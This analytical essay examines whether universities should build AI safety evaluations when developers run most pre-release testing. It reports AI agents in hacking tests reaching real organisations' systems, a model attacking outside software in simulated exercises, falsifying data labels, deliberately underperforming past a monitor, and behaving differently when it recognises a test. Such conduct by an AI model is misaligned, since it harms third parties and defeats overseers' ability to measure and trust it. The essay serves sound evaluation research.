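Academics need a developer's permission to test a model before its release, though not to repair a public benchmark. Developers now do much of this pre-release testing themselves, using in-house evaluations that they design and run on their own models. If these are better than anything outsiders could build, a university group has less reason to build another, although a developer testing its own product has an interest in the result.

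### What developers have that universities lack

Developers can test a model with its safeguards switched off. Commercial chatbots run with safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous replies, so an outsider who fails to get harmful help can't tell whether the model refused or a safeguard blocked the reply. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the model without these safeguards.

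OpenAI also ran one hacking test without the usual safeguards. It used some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which agents exploit security flaws to capture a hidden "flag", and planted a decoy flag in the surrounding test software, where the agent was not supposed to look. At maximum reasoning effort, OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem in 1.3% of runs.

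OpenAI could also study Astra during training. It found that as training went on, the model reasoned slightly more often about how people would grade or monitor it. Outsiders usually get only the finished model, so they can't see when this behavior began.

Developers know what people ask their models to do. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' use of Codex, kept each conversation up to its last turn, and had both Astra and Sol continue from there. Another model then checked the continuations for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, and flagged 34 of Astra's and 73 of Sol's.

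Sample size matters because the behaviour is so rare. With 1,000 tasks, a tester would expect less than one flag for Astra and one or two for Sol, far too few to tell the models apart. A university group could write 1,000 realistic tasks but could hardly write 54,000.

Anthropic's Economic Index similarly analyses customers' anonymised conversations to find out which kinds of work people do with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) noted that only AI providers can see this directly. The January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) covers both the company's consumer chatbot and its API, which mostly serves businesses. Builders of safety benchmarks lack these records of real requests.

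A developer's own staff records are even harder to get. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an attempt to provide that evidence. In a September 2026 post about the index, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. An outsider couldn't have produced that figure, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and an independent team could usefully check those ratings.

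Outsiders currently depend on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost entirely reliant on patchy, voluntary releases. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures that companies and others could track, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than staff. They also want to know whether automation speeds up new capabilities more than safety research. Outsiders can therefore decide what is worth measuring even when only a company can supply the data.

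AI companies' most obvious advantages in building evaluations are money and engineers, but these don't guarantee a better test. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, gives models self-contained tasks from many kinds of office work and has people judge the results. On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski guessed that it had cost millions of dollars. He thought OpenAI had wanted GDPval to be an early indicator of automation, but that productivity statistics hadn't since changed to match models' high scores.

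The Remote Labor Index, by CAIS and Scale AI, gives models real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork and asks human judges whether the customer would probably have accepted the work. When Greg Burnham discussed it and GDPval on the podcast, GDPval was close to saturated, while models were still failing badly on the Remote Labor Index. One model asked to draw the Superman logo submitted an unrecognisable blob. CAIS had a data company as its partner, so this was not a low-budget project. But the tests differed mainly in their choice of tasks, and choosing them didn't require having a frontier model.

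### Containing the agents under test

In 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the systems of real organisations. At OpenAI, agents working on difficult ExploitGym problems broke into Hugging Face. An evaluation can therefore harm people who have nothing to do with it, a risk that multiple-choice questions did not pose.

OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and encrypted copies of the model, according to its *Safety overview*. It also began monitoring all tool use by its Astra-based models inside the company, using a system that pages staff who can stop a run.

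A university that tests hacking agents would need comparable protection, at a minimum machines with no route to the internet, passwords that work nowhere else, complete logs, and someone on call with the authority to shut down a run at night. A doctoral student with a cloud account can't provide all this. Even companies with large security teams got it wrong, so several universities would do better to share one well-run facility than to build their own.

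The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a cheaper way to run one such test. It wanted to know whether the language model Astra would attack outside software projects if internet access seemed to have been left on by accident during a hacking exercise. Other language models simulated the response to every command, so Astra couldn't reach any real systems.

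A university could do the same with ordinary equipment. However, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in it. If a model misbehaves only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the test gives much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. AISI is running further experiments on this.

### Who built the tests in two system cards

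Counting the tests in the Astra card gives a rough idea of how much developers rely on their own work. The count covers the chapters on everyday safety, attacks on the model, health, factual errors and alignment. A test counts if it has its own name or heading and its own tasks. Versions of the same test count once, and a new analysis of a test already counted doesn't add to the total. Each test is credited to whoever assembled its tasks.

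| Builder | Tests | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 | HealthBench, Coding Deception |
| OpenAI, adapting an academic benchmark | 1 | ExploitGym with decoys |
| Government | 2 | AISI's tests of attacks on outside software and sabotage of safety research |
| Outside testing organisations | 2 | Gray Swan's hidden-instruction attacks, Apollo Research's tests of deception |
| University, used unchanged | 0 | |

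OpenAI built 17 of the 22 tests (77%) by itself. Counting HealthBench's four versions and Apollo's six scenarios separately would change its share to 20 of 30 (67%). The count gives a test with thousands of tasks the same weight as one with a few dozen, and it can't show which results affected the decision to release the model.

Outsiders' work is more visible in the chapters on monitoring and biology. One monitoring test builds its tasks from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and other public benchmarks. Another uses WMDP to check whether Astra can deliberately score badly without a monitor noticing. WMDP was built to measure hazardous knowledge, but others can use a public set of questions for purposes its builders never planned.

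The biology chapter provides the clearest evidence so far of an outside test influencing a decision. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra had reached its "High" threshold, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Outsiders contributed to three:

| Test | Outside contributor | OpenAI's threshold (%) | Astra's score (%) | Score with refusals counted as successes (%) |
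|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | SecureBio | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | FutureHouse, a research non-profit | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | Gryphon Scientific, a contractor | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |

The thresholds are based on human experts' performance. OpenAI counted refusals as successes to get an upper limit on ability, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. On the Gryphon questions, this raised Astra's score from well below the threshold to above it. By this measure Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI applied its High safeguards as a precaution.

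SecureBio wrote the questions and measured how well experts did on them, and OpenAI used the experts' results to set a threshold. This links a score to action, which Meta's report on its coding model did not do for WMDP. The score alone doesn't determine the action, because OpenAI describes its thresholds as indicative and weighs them alongside red-teaming and laboratory studies.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists four cyber evaluations in its summary: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. ExploitGym is the only one that OpenAI also uses in the chapters counted above. An academic benchmark can therefore still reach two leading developers quickly, even if one of them rebuilds it before use.

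Four names from one field aren't enough to calculate a percentage like OpenAI's. Comparing the two companies would be misleading anyway, because their cards differ so much in length and a company that describes more of its tests will seem to have built more of them. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that OpenAI's card for that model was stingy next to the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes.

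### Single answers and long interactions

Academics also tend to build a different kind of test from the ones developers report. In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted benchmarks into three types. In a response-centred benchmark such as MMLU, the model gets a fixed question and the tester marks its final answer. A task-driven benchmark adds tools, web access or running code, but the tester still mainly checks the outcome. In an interactive benchmark, the agent's actions change what it encounters later, and the score reflects what it did along the way.

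The difference matters when two agents reach the same result in different ways. Suppose both fix a bug and pass the hidden tests, but one finds the cause and changes two lines, while the other tries patches until one works and breaks an unrelated feature in the process. A benchmark that checks only the hidden tests gives them the same score, even though the second agent would be riskier to use on a hospital's software.

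The team took 43 benchmark families from the latest public reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team, and compared them with 360 academic benchmark papers from 2024 to 2026. The academic papers were more concentrated on single responses. With three types and two groups, the chance of a difference at least this large if the two mixes were really the same is

p = e^(−χ²/2) = e^(−7.09/2) = 0.029

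The difference is statistically significant but small. Cramér's V, a standard measure of its strength, is √(7.09/403) = 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The gap between the academic papers and the company reports is small and has several possible explanations. The academic papers go back to 2024, while the company reports are the most recent available, so part of the gap may reflect the growth of interactive tests over those years. A language model also sorted the academic papers by title and abstract. It agreed with the team's labels more than 90% of the time on a trial set, but even a few errors matter when the gap is so small. Xuan and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and don't claim to have covered either group completely.

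The comparison is also limited because the company list contains tests that developers chose to report, whoever built them, while the academic list contains tests that researchers published, whether or not anyone used them. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of agents that operate a computer, could appear in both. The result therefore doesn't show that companies build more interactive tests than universities, but it does suggest that a group that hopes developers will use its tests should pay more attention to agents.

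Xuan and colleagues attribute the gap to different priorities, since academics value tests that are easy to compare and repeat. Tests of agents are also much more expensive to run, which is probably another reason.

Many agent benchmarks record every action but score only whether the agent succeeded. A university group could enter this work without paying for new runs by rescoring those records for unsafe actions, wasted steps or recovery from mistakes. Xuan and colleagues found many benchmarks of task success but few of recovery, so scoring recovery would fill a gap. They also want benchmark builders to specify the starting state, the permitted tools and the number of retries, because changing any of these can alter the score.

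### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Outsiders who need money or access often get it from the companies they evaluate. FrontierMath is the best-known example. Epoch AI, a non-profit, announced the benchmark in November 2024 as a collection of hard, unpublished problems written by mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them; earlier models had solved less than 2%. At the same time, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

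OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known this. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, but admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder to be open with its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was preparing a set the company hadn't seen.

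No evidence emerged that OpenAI broke its promise, but outsiders had no way to check. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released o3 itself and got a score of about 10%. The lower score shows why people wanted a second measurement from someone other than OpenAI. OpenAI's figure wasn't necessarily false, since the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December and Epoch AI used an updated set of problems.

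In July 2025, Epoch AI released Tier 4, a harder section of FrontierMath with 50 problems, of which the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* presented a new edition of the tier with 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated about 14 months after its launch, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

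OpenAI's special access matters less for this result than it did for o3's. Astra's score of 97.6% means it failed only about one problem in 43, so it must have solved nearly all the problems that Epoch AI had kept from the company. When a model scores 25%, all its successes could in principle come from problems the sponsor has seen. A sponsor's access therefore does the most damage while a benchmark is still hard, which is also when people pay the most attention to the scores.

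The errors are a separate issue, and independence didn't prevent them. Few people can check a research-level proof, and these test problems were private. Even with expert authors, the non-profit builder needed about a year and a half to publish a thorough correction.

University groups can't realistically refuse all company money. On Epoch AI's podcast, the host remarked that hard benchmarks now cost millions of dollars to build, and few sponsors besides developers have both that much money and a strong interest in the result. A group can still protect itself with a contract that lets it name the sponsor from the first day and publish any result. The contract should also bar the sponsor from training on the test items and let the group withhold part of the test from the sponsor entirely.

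### Access on the developer's terms

Government testers can work without funding from AI companies but still need access to their models. AISI tested Astra before release, and its results differed from OpenAI's own. In OpenAI's decoy test, Astra never attacked systems outside its assignment. In AISI's simulated exercise, Astra carried out malicious actions, such as attacks on open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access.

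These results are compatible. OpenAI tested only two planted services, and it warns that a score of zero there is weak evidence about other situations. Astra's suspicion that AISI's exercise was simulated may also have affected its behavior. But anyone who saw only the in-house result would have been much more reassured about the model. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders design their own tests instead of just repeating the company's.

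Short deadlines and partial access limit what outside testers can conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It could make large numbers of requests and read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) on only two of those days. In one scenario, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in about half of all samples at the highest effort setting, Astra showed awareness that it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

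AISI likewise ran out of time to test how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent. On some long simulated tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. Both organisations have specialist staff and an existing relationship with OpenAI, so a professor who asks for access can expect less. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, only a group of testers would at first get the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

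Outsiders also have trouble checking a judgement that rests on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 points out that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Relying on the earlier assessment is a reasonable way to save effort, but if that assessment was wrong, the mistake may carry over to Opus 5, and an outsider would need access to both models to find it.

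Embedded evaluators could avoid some of these limits. They would work inside the company for long periods and could see models during training as well as at release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators from outside organisations. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same.

The independence of such evaluators will depend on details that a pledge doesn't settle, such as who chooses them, who pays them, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. Evaluators who work in the same office as the company's staff for a year may also adopt the staff's assumptions. A tenured academic on leave would be a good candidate because they have a secure job to return to, but their university would have to accept that the academic might never be free to publish the year's work.

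Governments have started to add pressure, but legal duties are still limited. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes an external auditor, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, takes effect in January 2027. Neither gives an ordinary university group the right to test an unreleased model.

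More auditing would still create work for academics. Auditors need agreed tests and rules for interpreting the results, and auditors paid by the developer have an incentive to choose lenient ones. Universities could write these standards or compare the work of different auditors without holding a frontier model's weights.

### Whether a public score can settle a decision

Better access doesn't solve every problem with benchmarks. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* summarises interviews by Hardy and colleagues with people who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against them. Everyone used benchmarks to compare models. Academics considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress, but people in product development and policy often found them inadequate for important decisions because the benchmarks' goals were vague or didn't reflect real use.

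The same complaint applied to tests that organisations had built in-house for a specific task. Private data and a large staff therefore don't ensure that a test measures what a decision-maker needs to know. Sanmi Koyejo co-authored the interview study, so this isn't an independent reading of it, and interviews can't show how common each opinion is. But the pattern fits SWE-bench, which people inside and outside OpenAI trusted for longer than they should have.

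Koyejo compares the two uses of a score to a compass and a certificate. A compass only needs to rank models correctly, and Hardt's examples showed that rankings can be reliable even when scores are not. Similarly, when another team built new test sets for ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but the order of the models hardly changed. Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs a certificate, and an error of 11 points in that decision could be disastrous.

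A misleading score also harms different people depending on who relies on it. A researcher who follows one wastes some of their own time, but if a regulator approves a dangerous model because of one, the public suffers. A company can try a product with a few users before committing to it, whereas a regulator often has to decide from published evidence while developers try to meet whatever standard it has set.

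Universities have the resources to build evaluations that guide research, which mostly help people who develop methods. Evaluations that certify a general-purpose model are much harder to build, because their builders would have to show that the score predicts the model's behaviour in actual use, and only developers have the records to check that. An academic who promises a regulator such a certification based on a public question set is therefore promising more than they can show.

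### Work that outsiders can still do

Developers are badly placed to set common scoring rules, since each would favour rules that suit its own models. On HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of medical advice, for example, longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI now subtracts points for length. The professional version subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. A rival that reported only its unadjusted score could seem 3.5 points better without giving better advice. A university group with medical colleagues could study how much longer answers help patients, then propose a correction for every company to use.

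Academics can also check developers' results wherever the test is public. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had configured the test wrongly. The company found this error itself, but academics could have found it by rerunning the questions. Outsiders couldn't do the same for the Codex simulation, which depends on private conversations. For such tests, a developer could give a small group of academics a random sample of its records so they could compare the automatic flags with their own judgement.

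The science of measurement is a better use of a university's time than another leaderboard if its results improve many tests at once. The most pressing problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In OpenAI's Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned a test, it still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. This is reassuring, but the exclusion would miss tasks in which a model suspected a test without mentioning it.

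Researchers could give an open model several versions of the same task that differ only in how artificial they look, then measure how its behaviour changes. The experiment doesn't need a frontier model or dangerous material, though someone would have to check that the results hold for larger models. Knowing which clues let a model recognise a test would help everyone who builds safety tests.

Some of the most useful human judges already work at or near universities. Burnham praised how Google had its model's solutions graded at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two judges scored each solution anonymously, using detailed marking guides and the same process as for the students' answers. Universities run many similar processes, such as doctoral examinations and peer review. Using one of them to judge a model's work would cost much less than creating a new panel of experts, provided the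 people who run it agree and their regular work doesn't suffer.

Finally, companies have little reason to measure some hazards. A developer is unlikely to publish a test of whether its chatbot plays down the company's scandals or recommends its products over better ones. It would also gain little from showing that heavy users gradually lose skills. Testing for the first two hazards requires only an API and a good set of questions. The third requires studying people over months or years, which universities have the experience and ethics boards to do. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted publicly funded computing to go to work that companies would otherwise neglect, including the scrutiny of large models, and tests like these would qualify.

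Developers may never adopt a test that embarrasses them, so the researchers building it should decide in advance who else would act on the result, such as a regulator, a journalist or a large customer. They should also find out before they start whether they can get access to the models they need. If a test needs an unreleased model without safeguards and no developer will provide one, better test questions can't make up for the lack of access, and a new safeguard for open models may be a better project for the year.
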